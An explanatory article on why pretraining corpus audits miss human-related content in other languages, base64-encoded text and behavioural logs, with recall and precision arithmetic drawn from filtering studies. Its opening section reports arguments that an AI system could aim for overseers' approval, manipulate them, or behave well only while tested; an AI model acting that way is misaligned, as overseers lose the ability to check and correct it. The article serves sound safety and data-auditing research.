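# Blind spots of corpus audits: other languages, encoded text and data that is not prose

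## What a corpus audit looks for and when it has a blind spot

A language model learns from a training corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words. Most of that text usually comes from the web, and much of it concerns people, including their arguments, medical complaints and opinions of AI. Some researchers would train certain models on much narrower material, such as mathematics or physical science, so that the models learn little about people or AI systems. Before anyone relies on such a model, someone has to check that the corpus is as narrow as intended. This check is called a corpus audit, and it uses search, classifiers, sampling or reading to look for a stated kind of content in a training dataset.

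Here, the audit looks for human-related content, meaning data from which a model could learn about people, whether or not the data mentions them. The usual tools, English keyword lists and classifiers trained on English prose, detect mentions of people in English. They can miss Slovak text, encoded text, and a log of door-card swipes that names nobody, although a model could learn about people from any of these.

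### The case for leaving people out, and the case against

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out the argument for building AI systems without "human models", meaning any learned representation of what people want, approve of or tend to do. The main worry is that human models make a system's work harder to check. Suppose a powerful AI system designs a new city's transit network and engineers review the plan before anyone builds it. If the system has no model of people, a plan that looks good to the engineers probably looks good because it is good. A system that has learned what engineers approve of can also aim for their approval directly, and a bad plan that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which raises the student's marks but makes them a worse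 measure of what the student has learned. Leaving out human models does not remove the problem, because engineers who reject every design they dislike and then adjust the system also select for bad plans that look good. But that selection acts between versions of the system and not inside its own search, and Kumar and Garrabrant expect its effect to be weaker.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming mistakes. If a bug reverses the sign of a system's objective, they would rather the objective be about puzzles than human preferences. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers also has much of what it needs to manipulate them. More speculatively, a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system built to predict goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts. Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk of goal-directed parts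 is small.

A system that knows nothing about people is hard to use, because someone must first turn a vague human wish into a precise task that never refers to humans. Modelling people may also be the best route to good performance. And probably no task is entirely free of information about people, since even abstract puzzles carry some about whoever designed them. Other safety researchers mainly object that human oversight itself teaches a system about humans. Feedback on how a model reached its answer carries information about the person giving it, so a developer who insists on a human-free model gives up a tool that might have made the model safer.

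A related proposal would remove a narrower set of documents, those about AI systems and how to control them. In *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, Beren Millidge (2023) argues that to behave well only while people are testing it, a misaligned model would need to know that it is a model in training, how training changes it, how testing differs from real use, and what its overseers look for. Millidge argues that a model could not work this out from scratch, and so proposes deleting the documents that supply it. The crude version deletes machine-learning preprints along with LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of the discussion of AI safety. Millidge guesses that this would remove about 80% of the offending material.

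Many plans for AI safety rely on AI models to help with the research, and models can hardly help without having read any of it. Millidge agrees, but answers that developers could train a model without this material, test it, and teach the withheld research only to models that pass. A more recent objection comes from an experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The team trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and gave them questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The version trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Another version, for which the team replaced the 9.3% of pretraining data that a blocklist flagged as AI-related, chose it 31% of the time. A version trained on all the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well chose it 9% of the time. On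 questions for which the team had generated no matching documents, the three figures were 40%, 22% and 6%.

Removing documents about AI helped, but adding documents helped much more and didn't require anyone to find all the existing ones. These results come from small models answering questions with two answer choices. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering when the knowledge itself is dangerous, as with detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

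### The steps of an audit

Auditors mostly reuse the tools that clean web text for training, in roughly the same order. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, documents those tools in unusual detail. The first step is text extraction, which turns a web page, PDF or office file into plain text. The Olmo developers extracted text from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used separate software for 238 million academic PDFs. They then dropped web pages with too many symbols or too few letters, and PDFs that were more than 30% tables or 20% numbers. They meant these rules to improve quality, but the rules also determine how much encoded text and tabular data is left for an auditor to check.

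The next step is language identification, in which a small classifier labels each line or document with its language. The Olmo developers kept web documents that contain English text. The pipeline in *CORTEX* (2026) checks language three times, first with a fast filter, then with a more careful classifier, and finally with a quality score that marks down text in the wrong language. An auditor's conclusions depend on what happens to the rejected documents. The model doesn't train on them if the pipeline deletes them, but it does if the auditor only uses the label to choose which documents to search, because the unsearched ones stay in the corpus.

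The auditor then runs a keyword list, which flags documents containing certain words or phrases, followed by a topic classifier, a trained model that scores how likely a document is to be about a given subject. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained models from scratch without that information, which cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random baseline. A classifier can catch a paraphrase that no keyword list contains, but its subjects may be broad. The Olmo classifier sorts documents into 24 topics, so a page on optics with two paragraphs about a physicist's divorce could easily be labelled "Science and Technology".

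Last, somebody reads a sample. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, October 2026) reports an audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a web corpus in more than a thousand languages. An AI agent searched 26.5 million documents for systematic defects and wrote a rule to select each kind. A native speaker then labelled 255 documents without knowing which rule, if any, had picked them. The labels supported six of the agent's seven findings, including a machine-generated content farm of 1.4 million documents that the corpus's own filters had let through. Šuppa and colleagues state that this reading estimates precision, not recall.

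### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of the target content that a filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged content that is target content. Suppose a physics corpus holds a million documents, of which 1,000 are about people. A keyword list flags 800 documents, and 600 of those are about people. Precision is 600 out of 800, or 75%, and recall is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. The other 400 documents about people are the residue, the target content that remains after the auditor deletes everything flagged.

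Anyone can measure precision by reading the flagged documents. Recall is harder, because it depends on documents that nobody has flagged. The usual estimate, as in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), takes a random sample from the flagged documents and another from the unflagged ones, and works out

recall = R₁ / (R₁ + R₀),

where R₁ is the number of target documents in the flagged part and R₀ the number in the rest. In the physics corpus, R₀ is 400 among 999,200 documents, about one in 2,500. A reader who draws 2,400 unflagged documents should expect to meet one of them, and has nearly four chances in ten of meeting none. Finding none puts estimated recall at 100%, finding one puts it at 59%, and finding two at 42%. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, a critique of document searches in lawsuits, warn that samples of 385 or even 2,400 give only a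 coarse estimate of recall, which may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success. The Slovak audit ran into a similar limit. Its random control came to 25 labelled documents, with a defect rate of 8% and a margin of error reaching up to 25%.

People running a search can fail to notice poor recall when precision is high. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested keyword search on just under 40,000 documents from a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers and two paralegals refined each query until the lawyer felt sure of having more than 75% of the relevant documents. Average precision was 79%, but average recall was only 20%. That figure was an upper limit, because Blair and Maron looked for missed documents only in the parts of the database where they expected to find many.

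The searches missed documents for reasons that also apply to corpus audits. The lawyers searched for "accident", but people involved in it had called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with "we all know why we're here". A search for "steel quantity" missed documents that counted girders and beams. The searchers used three key terms for one request, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that turned up relevant documents.

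Adding steps does not necessarily help. Grossman and Cormack point out that when each method works only on what the previous one passed along, their recalls multiply. For example, a keyword search with 70% recall, software with 80% and human review with 75% together find only 42% of the relevant documents. An auditor can avoid some of this loss by deleting whatever either the list or the classifier flags, but cannot avoid losses from text extraction this way, because every later tool works on the extracted text.

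Researchers have measured recall for real filters on pretraining data, including O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Ignorance*, but any such figure holds only for the documents used to estimate it. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a survey of 1,522 papers, provides an example from outside AI safety. A second reader rechecked 122 rejected records and found seven that belonged in the survey, which put the recall of the screening at 98.6%. The survey team notes that this figure covers only what their searches returned, and that they searched only in English.

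### Blind spots and their causes

A blind spot is content that the model can learn from but the audit cannot recognise. An audit can also miss content because a keyword is misspelt or a classifier score falls just under the cut-off. A longer keyword list or a lower cut-off will catch these ordinary misses, with some loss of precision, but will not catch a blind spot.

Both halves of the definition have to hold, so the same content can be a blind spot for one model and not for another. For example, a web page might include a photograph of a shop window displaying a handwritten notice about a missing child. A text-only model trains on the page's extracted text, not the photograph, so the notice is not a blind spot for that model. If a developer trains a second model on the images as well and keeps the same text-based audit, the notice becomes a blind spot. An auditor therefore has to know which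 model will train on the data, and in what form.

Some blind spots arise because the audit never receives the content. Suppose a model trains on scanned geometry textbooks, and a pupil has filled the margins of one with remarks about her classmates. If the auditors search only the extracted text, and the extraction software skips handwriting, they will miss her remarks. Shortcuts in a real pipeline can have the same effect. *Olmo 3* looked for sensitive personal information in PDFs by having a language model read only the first page of each document.

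An audit can also miss content that is in a form its tools can't process. Suppose a programmer converts an old email to base64, an encoding that rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and pastes it into a test file in a numerical library as filler. An English keyword list will match nothing in it, and a classifier trained on prose will return a meaningless score. Both do little better on a letter in Slovak. Decoding or translating the text first would fix this, but only if the auditors think to do it.

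The hardest cases are those in which the audit reads the content correctly and finds no mention of a person. An engineering corpus might include a log from the lifts of an office building, with columns for the time, the floor of departure and the floor of arrival. A careful reader could check every row and correctly report that none mentions a person. Yet a model that learns to predict the next row has to learn when the working day starts, when people go to lunch and how few come in on a Sunday. The log is a behavioural record, which means data that records what people did without describing them. A list of chess moves is another example. The habits behind the log are latent variables, unstated facts that shape the data. Kumar and Garrabrant's puzzles, which contain traces of whoever designed them, are a similar case.

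Language models can infer information that no single training document contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of noisy distances and compass directions between places with labels such as "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Afterwards the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, which country it was in and what people ate there, though no training example contained this information. Other models learned a coin's bias from training examples that each recorded one flip. The ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated structures. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models made a different kind of inference, using facts from earlier training to make sense of later data.

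GPT-3.5's training data already included a great deal about Paris, and the distances only identified which city was meant. A model trained only on lift logs would not learn the word "lunch", but it could still learn that the lifts fill up at noon.

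## Tests of filters and what their recall figures cover

O'Brien and colleagues describe their filter and its test documents in enough detail to work out what its recall figures cover. The filter looks for "biothreat proxy knowledge", their term for facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Recall figures for biology do not carry over to human-related content, but the filter is still a useful illustration because it combines a keyword list and a classifier, as an audit for human-related content probably would.

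### A keyword list in front of a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built the keyword list from 15,231 scientific papers in an expert-curated collection on the target subjects. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from each paper and then checked each term's relevance to biological risk. The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in papers on the target subjects. The final list has 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses", "aedes albopictus" (a mosquito) and "taq dna polymerase" (an enzyme that copies DNA).

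The filter counts these terms in every document and sends any document with fewer than two straight into the training data. This happened to 91.58% of the pretraining documents, or about 375 million out of 410 million. The stricter version of the filter deletes all the others. A milder version sends them to ModernBERT, a small language model that the team had trained to score how likely a document is to contain the target knowledge. The team set the cut-off at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the classifier deletes even documents that score only slightly above zero. But it never scores the documents that the list has let through, so the recall of the whole filter cannot be higher than that of the list.

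If a Russian newspaper prints a long article on how a laboratory altered a virus, the article stays in the corpus because the listed terms are English and don't match the Cyrillic text. But two terms could well match in a Russian research paper, because Russian biologists usually write species names in Latin letters and many of their papers include an English abstract. The paper would then go to a classifier trained on English documents, and its score would be hard to predict.

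Suppose someone converts an English virology paper to base64. The word "virus" becomes "dmlydXM=". Multi-word terms cannot match, because base64 has no spaces. A short term such as "eif2b" could turn up by chance, but two such matches in one document would be very unlikely. The filter therefore keeps the paper without sending it to the classifier.

A log file gets through in much the same way. A machine that copies DNA might record the time, the temperature and the brightness of each sample every few seconds. If the first line names the enzyme "taq dna polymerase", the log contains one listed term, one fewer than the filter needs to flag it. The lift log from the previous section would also pass a filter based on words about people, since it contains only times and floor numbers.

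O'Brien and colleagues trained on DCLM, an English-language web corpus, so they had less reason to worry about Russian than if they had used a multilingual corpus. This doesn't tell us how much non-English text remains in corpora described as English.

### The test behind the 98% figure

O'Brien and colleagues report that the keyword list has a recall of 98.02% on one test set and 98.21% on a larger one. The smaller set contains 9,782 target documents, of which the list missed about 194. These documents are 2,444 scientific papers from the same expert collection that supplied the terms, and 7,338 rewrites in which a smaller Llama model turned the papers into lecture transcripts, exams or articles. The team kept these papers and rewrites separate from the ones used to build the list, so the result is good evidence that the list works on English scientific writing about these subjects and on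 text derived from it.

The larger set adds 7,664 web pages, because ordinary pages differ from scientific papers. Llama 3.3 70B judged that 1,027 of them contained the target knowledge. However, the team had taken these pages from among those that the keyword list had already flagged. The list's recall on them is therefore 100% by construction, however many similar pages it missed elsewhere. The reported figure follows from simple arithmetic:

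(9,782 × 0.9802 + 1,027) / 10,809 = 0.9821

The precision figures confirm this. Precision fell from 58.28% on the smaller set to 44.02% on the larger one, which implies about 6,636 more false alarms. The larger set has 6,637 more documents without target knowledge, so the list must have flagged nearly all of them too.

The published numbers also allow a rough estimate of how few target documents the list could miss if its recall on web pages were 98%. The list flagged about 34.5 million pretraining documents. Llama classified 11% of the sampled pages as containing target knowledge, which would mean some 3.9 million target documents if the sample was typical. For 98% recall, the 375 million unflagged documents could include at most about 80,000 with target knowledge, or one in 4,700. If the true rate were one in 1,000, recall would be 91%, and at one in 100 it would be 51%. A random sample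 of unflagged pages could distinguish these cases, and a language model could do most of the reading, but the test sets contain no such sample.

The team did have another way to check the filter, which was to train models on the filtered data and question them. The models had 6.9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions about the target subjects, where guessing gives 25%, the model trained on unfiltered data got 43% right and the filtered models got between 34% and 37%. In a harder version, the models had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The unfiltered model then scored 36% and the filtered models between 24% and 27%, which is about what guessing would give. Their average on general knowledge tests stayed within two percentage points of the unfiltered model's. The filtered models also remained fairly ignorant after the team deliberately trained them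 on about 300 million tokens of the forbidden material. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which developers measure text.)

These results are some evidence of good recall on English web pages. If the list had missed half the target content, the filtered models would probably have scored above chance on the harder questions. But the corpus and the questions were both in English, so the results provide little evidence of how well a filter would perform on a corpus with a lot of non-English text, encoded text or logs.

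### Recall by format

A single recall figure is an average over formats. If *s* is the share of the target content that is in a given format, and *r* is the filter's recall on that format, then

overall recall = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …

with one term for each format. Suppose a corpus contains 2 billion tokens of target content. The figures below are invented.

| Format | Target tokens | Recall | Tokens caught | Tokens left |
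|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 1,800 million | 98% | 1,764 million | 36 million |
| Other languages | 120 million | 5% | 6 million | 114 million |
| Encoded text and logs | 80 million | 0% | 0 | 80 million |
| All formats | 2,000 million | 88.5% | 1,770 million | 230 million |

An auditor who had tested the filter only on English prose would report 98% recall and expect 40 million tokens to remain. In fact 230 million remain, almost six times as many. Improving the English filter would barely help, because even a perfect one would leave 194 million tokens.

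The shares in the formula are shares of the target content, not of the corpus, and the two can differ widely. In this example, English prose makes up 90% of the target content before filtering but only 16% of what remains afterward, so another pass with English tools would remove much less than the first. The same problem arises when an auditor receives a corpus already cleaned with English tools. Most of the documents may be in English while most of the remaining target content is not.

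If an auditor has tested only one format, the formula still gives limits for overall recall. For example, if 90% of the target content is English prose and the filter catches 98% of it, overall recall is between 88.2% (if the filter catches nothing else) and 98.2% (if it catches everything else). The gap between the limits equals the share of target content in untested formats. To narrow it, the auditor has to test those formats or show that they contain little target content. The second is difficult with tools that cannot recognise target content in those formats.

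### Quality classifiers in other languages

Much recent work on filtering multilingual pretraining data is about quality, not subject matter. A quality classifier selects text that seems worth training on, such as clear explanations. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, built a separate classifier for each of 20 languages. For each language they collected up to 80,000 good examples, including exam questions and answers to instructions, and an equal number of random web documents. In one version, the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa converted each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a small network learned to tell the two groups' embeddings apart. On a test of general knowledge, a language model trained on the selected text could match one trained on unselected text while using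 as little as 15% of the tokens.

XLM-RoBERTa can process at most 512 tokens, so in this version Messmer and colleagues used only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each document. This is reasonable for judging quality, since a document that starts out well written usually stays that way. But an auditor who used the same method to find personal anecdotes would miss any that appear later in a document.

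A classifier may not need any examples in the language it has to judge. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained one on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and applied it to French. Its ranking of French documents had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking from a classifier trained on French, where 1 would mean the same order. A language model trained on the French text that the Nordic classifier selected scored 41.5% on average, against 40.9% for one trained on the French classifier's selection and 39.5% for one trained on unfiltered text. The Nordic classifier was evidently about as useful as the French one, since changing only the random sample used to train a classifier moved the French results by 0.8 points, more than the gap between the two.

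Turki and colleagues warn that their classifiers may have learned to recognise formatting, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles, which looks similar in every language. Formatting works well enough for selecting good text, but it would not work for finding human-related content, which can appear in a recipe or a court judgment as easily as in an encyclopedia.

Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, extended the approach to more than 100 languages. They had a language model translate about five million web documents into English, ran existing English classifiers on the translations, and trained a new classifier to predict the resulting scores from the original text. The new classifier could distinguish encyclopedia-style text from ordinary web pages even in languages left out of its training, including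 Basque, which has no known relatives, but its scores in those languages were lower. An auditor could use the same method to turn an English topic classifier into a multilingual one.

Low scores did no harm in this case, because Sabolčec and colleagues kept the best 10% of documents within each language, which depends only on how the documents rank. An auditor cannot do the same, because nobody knows beforehand what percentage of the Basque documents is about people. The auditor needs a fixed cut-off above which a document counts as target content. If scores run low in Basque, a cut-off chosen on English documents will miss Basque documents whose English versions it would have caught. The Nordic classifier had the same weakness. It generally gave French text low scores, though it ranked the documents well.

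None of these three studies measured recall for a topic. Waldendorf, Haddow and colleagues came somewhat closer in *Multilingual Data Filtering using Synthetic Data from Large Language Models* (2025), where they used labels from a large language model to train small filters that select text from a particular subject area, including in languages the large model does not officially support. They judged the filters by how well translation systems performed after training on the selected text. This test can show that a filter selects useful documents, but not how many relevant ones it missed.

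### Unequal removal rates

Some filters remove much more text in one language than in another, which may look like evidence of a blind spot. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested an unusual filter based on gradients rather than wording. A gradient estimates how training on an example would change a model, and the filter compares each example's gradient with those of a set of unsafe responses. The team applied it to Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 examples for fine-tuning chatbots, and removed the 20% most similar to the unsafe responses.

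In the part of Tulu 3 that consists of real conversations with chatbots, the filter removed 18.7% of conversations on average. It removed about 27% of those in English (1.46 times the average) and between about 5% and 12% of those in every other major language (0.26 to 0.65 times the average). The pattern was similar in a multilingual part of the collection where only 6.7% of the examples were in English.

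This could mean that the filter misses unsafe material in other languages, but it does not have to. If *p* is the share of documents that really are target content, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags by mistake, then

removal rate = p × r + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose the filter has no false alarms and removes 27% of English conversations and 9% of Russian ones. If 30% of the English conversations are target content, recall in English is 90%. Recall in Russian is also 90% if 10% of the Russian conversations are target content, but it is only 30% if 30% of them are. An auditor couldn't tell which is true from the removal rates alone, and would need someone who reads Russian to label a sample of the conversations the filter kept.

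Reddy and colleagues suggest that Tulu 3 may be very clean. Alternatively, the unsafe responses used for comparison may have been in English, which alone could have made English conversations look more similar to them. Either way, the result concerns fine-tuning data, which developers usually select more carefully than web text for pretraining.

False alarms can also produce unequal rates. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four pretraining filters: a list of slurs, a list of sexual vocabulary, and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list of sexual vocabulary flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters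 had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so this percentage doesn't apply to their output as a whole, but it suggests that much of the extra removal was a mistake.

The same audit shows how hard it is to count misses, even in English. Stranisci and colleagues also ran three guardrails, models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, one guardrail marked 2,948 as toxic or demeaning, a category that three of the four filters should cover. These might be misses, but the annotators would also have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, so many of the 2,948 sentences may be harmless. The audit could not reveal misses in other languages because the team had discarded all non-English text beforehand.

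### Tests with labelled documents

Comparing recall across languages requires reliably labelled documents in each language. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) created such a test for personal data. They generated 13,427 artificial records in 25 languages, marked every name, number and other personal detail, and ran five detectors on 1,000 of the records. Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool that combines fixed patterns with name-recognition software, found 7% of the most sensitive details, such as a person's religion or date of birth. Two large language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77%. Both models did better than the other three detectors in all 25 languages.

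The difference was even greater for partial details, such as "J. Smith" instead of "John Smith". Presidio found 2% of these, and the two models found 78% and 84%. An auditor who relies on fixed patterns may therefore miss most of the personal data in a multilingual corpus, and could recover much of it by switching to a language model. Newer models would probably find more. But these percentages are averages over 25 languages, and the test had only 40 records per language, which is too few to give a precise figure for any one language. The records are also artificial, and real documents may be messier.

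Other tests report only F1, a score that combines precision and recall. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025) combined fixed patterns with a language model to find personal data in 13 regions whose languages have little training data. The combination had an F1 score 17% higher than language models without the patterns, and 82% higher than smaller models trained to recognise names. This suggests that a combination may be the best tool for an audit, but better precision can raise an F1 score even if the tool misses just as much.

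Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built a classifier for harmful text that supports 100 languages after training on only 13. To choose the 13, they grouped the 100 languages by how similar their embeddings were and picked one or two data-rich languages from each group. The classifier did better than others of its size. But for languages other than English, both the training and test examples were machine translations from English. An advantage of translated tests is that the same document appears in every language, so if the classifier flags the English version and misses the Hausa one, differences in subject matter cannot explain the gap. But people who write in Hausa use slang, spellings and references that a translation from English is unlikely to contain, so recall on text originally written in Hausa could be lower.

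A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless text because of its script. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on another multilingual safety classifier, describes a shortcut in which a non-Latin script is enough to raise a text's unsafe score. A classifier with this fault would have excellent recall in Russian because it would flag nearly everything in Russian. Reports therefore need to give precision as well as recall for each language. HaloGuard's developers used a separate multilingual test during training for this reason, and they state that English benchmarks "cannot certify that the learned boundary transfers across languages".

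### How far better classifiers would help

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters make mistakes, but they expect these to be "a tractable engineering problem" rather than an inherent limit of filtering. For other languages, the evidence mostly supports this view. Classifiers can rank text in languages they were not trained on, and large language models can find personal data in 25 languages far better than fixed patterns can. Developers can choose from several methods to build a topic classifier for Russian or Slovak.

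Replacing ModernBERT with a multilingual model would change little if an English keyword list still decided which documents the classifier receives. O'Brien and colleagues used the list because it takes little computing, but judging by their figures, they could have done without it. Running the classifier on the 8.42% of pretraining documents that the list flagged took about 0.2% of the computing needed to train a model. Running it on all the documents would have taken about 2.6%, if the others are of similar length.

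Translating everything into English would take much more compute. Sabolčec and colleagues needed about 750 GPU hours for five million documents. At that rate, 410 million documents would take about 61,000 GPU hours, roughly four times what O'Brien and colleagues needed to train one of their models. Translating only the foreign documents in a mostly English corpus would be feasible, as long as language identification detects them.

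Testing may be the larger job. To set a suitable cut-off for each language, an auditor needs labelled documents in that language, preferably ones its speakers wrote. In the Slovak audit described earlier, a native speaker labelled 255 documents. Doing this for 100 languages would take 25,500 labels and native speakers of each language. Language models could do much of the labelling, but someone would still have to check their labels in the languages the models handle worst. For a small language, an auditor might reasonably skip the test and delete all the text, though this would also remove any useful mathematics or physics it contained.

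A multilingual classifier does not help with base64, which is not a language. Finding and decoding the encoded passages is a separate engineering problem.

Recall is harder to measure on logs because it is unclear what the test should count as a miss. Someone first has to label which logs are target content. The lift log is target content by the definition used here, but a labeller looking for mentions of people would mark it as clean, and a classifier trained on such labels would learn to do the same. The test would then not count the log as a miss, and the measured recall could be 100%.

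## Counts of other languages in finished corpora

A corpus described as English almost always contains some text in other languages. An auditor with English tools needs to know how much, because those tools can miss problems in that text. Researchers have estimated the amount by reading samples and by running language identification on every line. More recently, they have used AI agents and the vocabularies that tokenizers learn from a corpus.

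### Reading by hand

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022), in *Quality at a Glance*, had 51 volunteers check 205 corpora from five public collections. Each corpus covered one language, and some paired every sentence with a translation. The volunteers read about 100 lines from each corpus and marked every line as correct, mistranslated, in the wrong language or not language at all. They found no correct lines in 15 corpora, and fewer than half the lines were usable in 87.

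In mC4, a collection of web text in 101 languages, much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language spoken in Ghana. Romanised corpora, in which Latin letters replace a language's usual script, were among the worst. The part of mC4 labelled romanised Japanese contained Spanish, French, English and Portuguese.

Overall averages hid these failures. In mC4, 72% of lines were correct when every language was weighted equally, but the figure rose to 93% when every sentence was, because eight large languages make up most of the collection and had almost no incorrect lines.

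When volunteers sorted lines in a language they didn't know into correct and incorrect, they agreed with proficient readers on 79% of lines in one collection and 98% in another. An auditor who reads only English could therefore usefully check a multilingual sample.

Reading 100 lines will expose a corpus that is mostly mislabelled, which is what Kreutzer and colleagues wanted to find, but it is a poor way to find small amounts of text in another language. If 1% of the lines in an English corpus are in another language, the chance that a sample of 100 includes none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

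### Counting line by line

Software can check the language of every line in a corpus. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran fastText, a small, fast language identifier, on six corpora used to train English models. fastText gives each line a language label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. They counted a line as non-English if fastText labeled it as another language with a score above 0.6. For C4, the largest corpus, they processed the first 50 million documents, about 14% of the total, and extrapolated to the rest.

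All six corpora contained text in other languages. The estimates range from 322,000 tokens in BookCorpus, a collection of books, to 406 million in C4, with 201 million in CC-News. The shares are small, at about 0.01% of the tokens in a corpus of stories and 1.5% in CC-News. But CC-News had 42.5 million tokens of Albanian and 36.6 million of Spanish, and most of that text is probably about people because it comes from news articles.

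Blevins and Zettlemoyer checked the labels by reading 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. Most were wholly or partly in another language. In the stories corpus, however, 77 of the 200 lines were false alarms: 55 were plain English and 22 contained no natural language. Many of the mislabelled English lines were short pieces of dialogue in non-standard spelling, such as "Dere's buzzards circlin' ova dem trees." C4 had only four false alarms in 200.

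Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not read any of the unflagged lines, which fastText had either labelled as English or given another label with a score below 0.6. A Spanish sentence in the middle of an English paragraph would usually be in one of these lines. The totals for C4 and CC-News could therefore be too low, since few of the lines flagged in those corpora were mistakes and an unknown number of foreign lines went unflagged.

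The leaked text seems to have affected the models. RoBERTa, an English model whose training data included about 222 million foreign tokens, was better at predicting missing words in languages with more leaked text. The rank correlation across languages was 0.67 for the smaller version and 0.69 for the larger one, where 1 means identical rankings. For identifying parts of speech, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.67. A language's similarity to English predicted RoBERTa's performance less well. In BERT, an older model trained on only 1.3 million foreign tokens, the correlations with leaked text were weaker, at about 0.26 for missing words and 0.31 to 0.34 for parts of speech.

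These are correlations, and Blevins and Zettlemoyer suggest retraining the models on verified English text to confirm the effect. The tests also measured how well the models handle a language, not what they know about people. Still, a model that can parse Albanian after training on Albanian news has at least some of the ability needed to learn from what the news says.

How much a model can learn from leaked text also depends on its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer of T5, the model trained on C4, replaces characters it doesn't know with a placeholder. About 40% of the tokens it produces from Greek text are placeholders, so T5 could have learned little from the Greek in C4. RoBERTa's tokenizer works on bytes, so it can represent any script. A Greek page that an audit misses could therefore matter for RoBERTa but have almost no effect on T5.

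A smaller check can be enough when the question is narrower. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) needed corpora with almost no English, and reports testing 5,000 lines from each with GlotLID, which identifies about 2,000 languages. In the nine main corpora, at most 0.1% of lines were confidently English, which the paper takes to mean no more than about 1 megabyte of English in 1,000. But 0.1% of 5,000 is five lines, and five hits are compatible with a true share of up to about 0.23%. The check also ignored lines with a confidence below 0.9. In the Swahili corpus, which was not one of the nine, 1.54% of lines were English.

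### Errors of language identification

Most identifiers compare the short letter sequences in a line with those typical of each language. This works very well on clean paragraphs, but short lines contain too little to compare. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) collected 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, labelled by volunteers who mostly spoke them. They discarded lines of fewer than ten characters because identifying the language was no longer a meaningful task. The volunteers had trouble with short lines too, and between them had labelled "Post a Comment" as five different languages.

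Common letter sequences can also mislead an identifier on longer lines. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, found that half of the web text their identifier labelled as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, was English. The English sentences all contained the word "essay" at least three times, and "essay" is full of letter sequences that are frequent in Oromo.

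A language identifier's score on clean text is a poor guide to its accuracy on web text. GlotLID had an average F1 score of 96.5% on professionally translated sentences and 68.6% on the web lines collected by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, counting only languages it supports. Part of the drop comes from the different mix of languages in the two sets. Across a combination of tests, GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, scored slightly below GlotLID on 76 common languages (91.8% against 93.5%) and far below it on African languages (66.6% against 90.6%). Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

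Even 68.6% could be too high. The volunteers labelled pages that existing datasets and identifiers, including GlotLID, had already assigned to their language, so text that no identifier recognises had little chance of entering the test. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues drew all the web pages in their larger test set from those their keyword list had flagged.

Rare languages cause a different problem. If a language makes up a share *x* of the corpus, and the identifier has recall *r* and wrongly gives that label to a share *f* of all other text, then, as Caswell and colleagues point out,

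precision = x × r / (x × r + (1 − x) × f).

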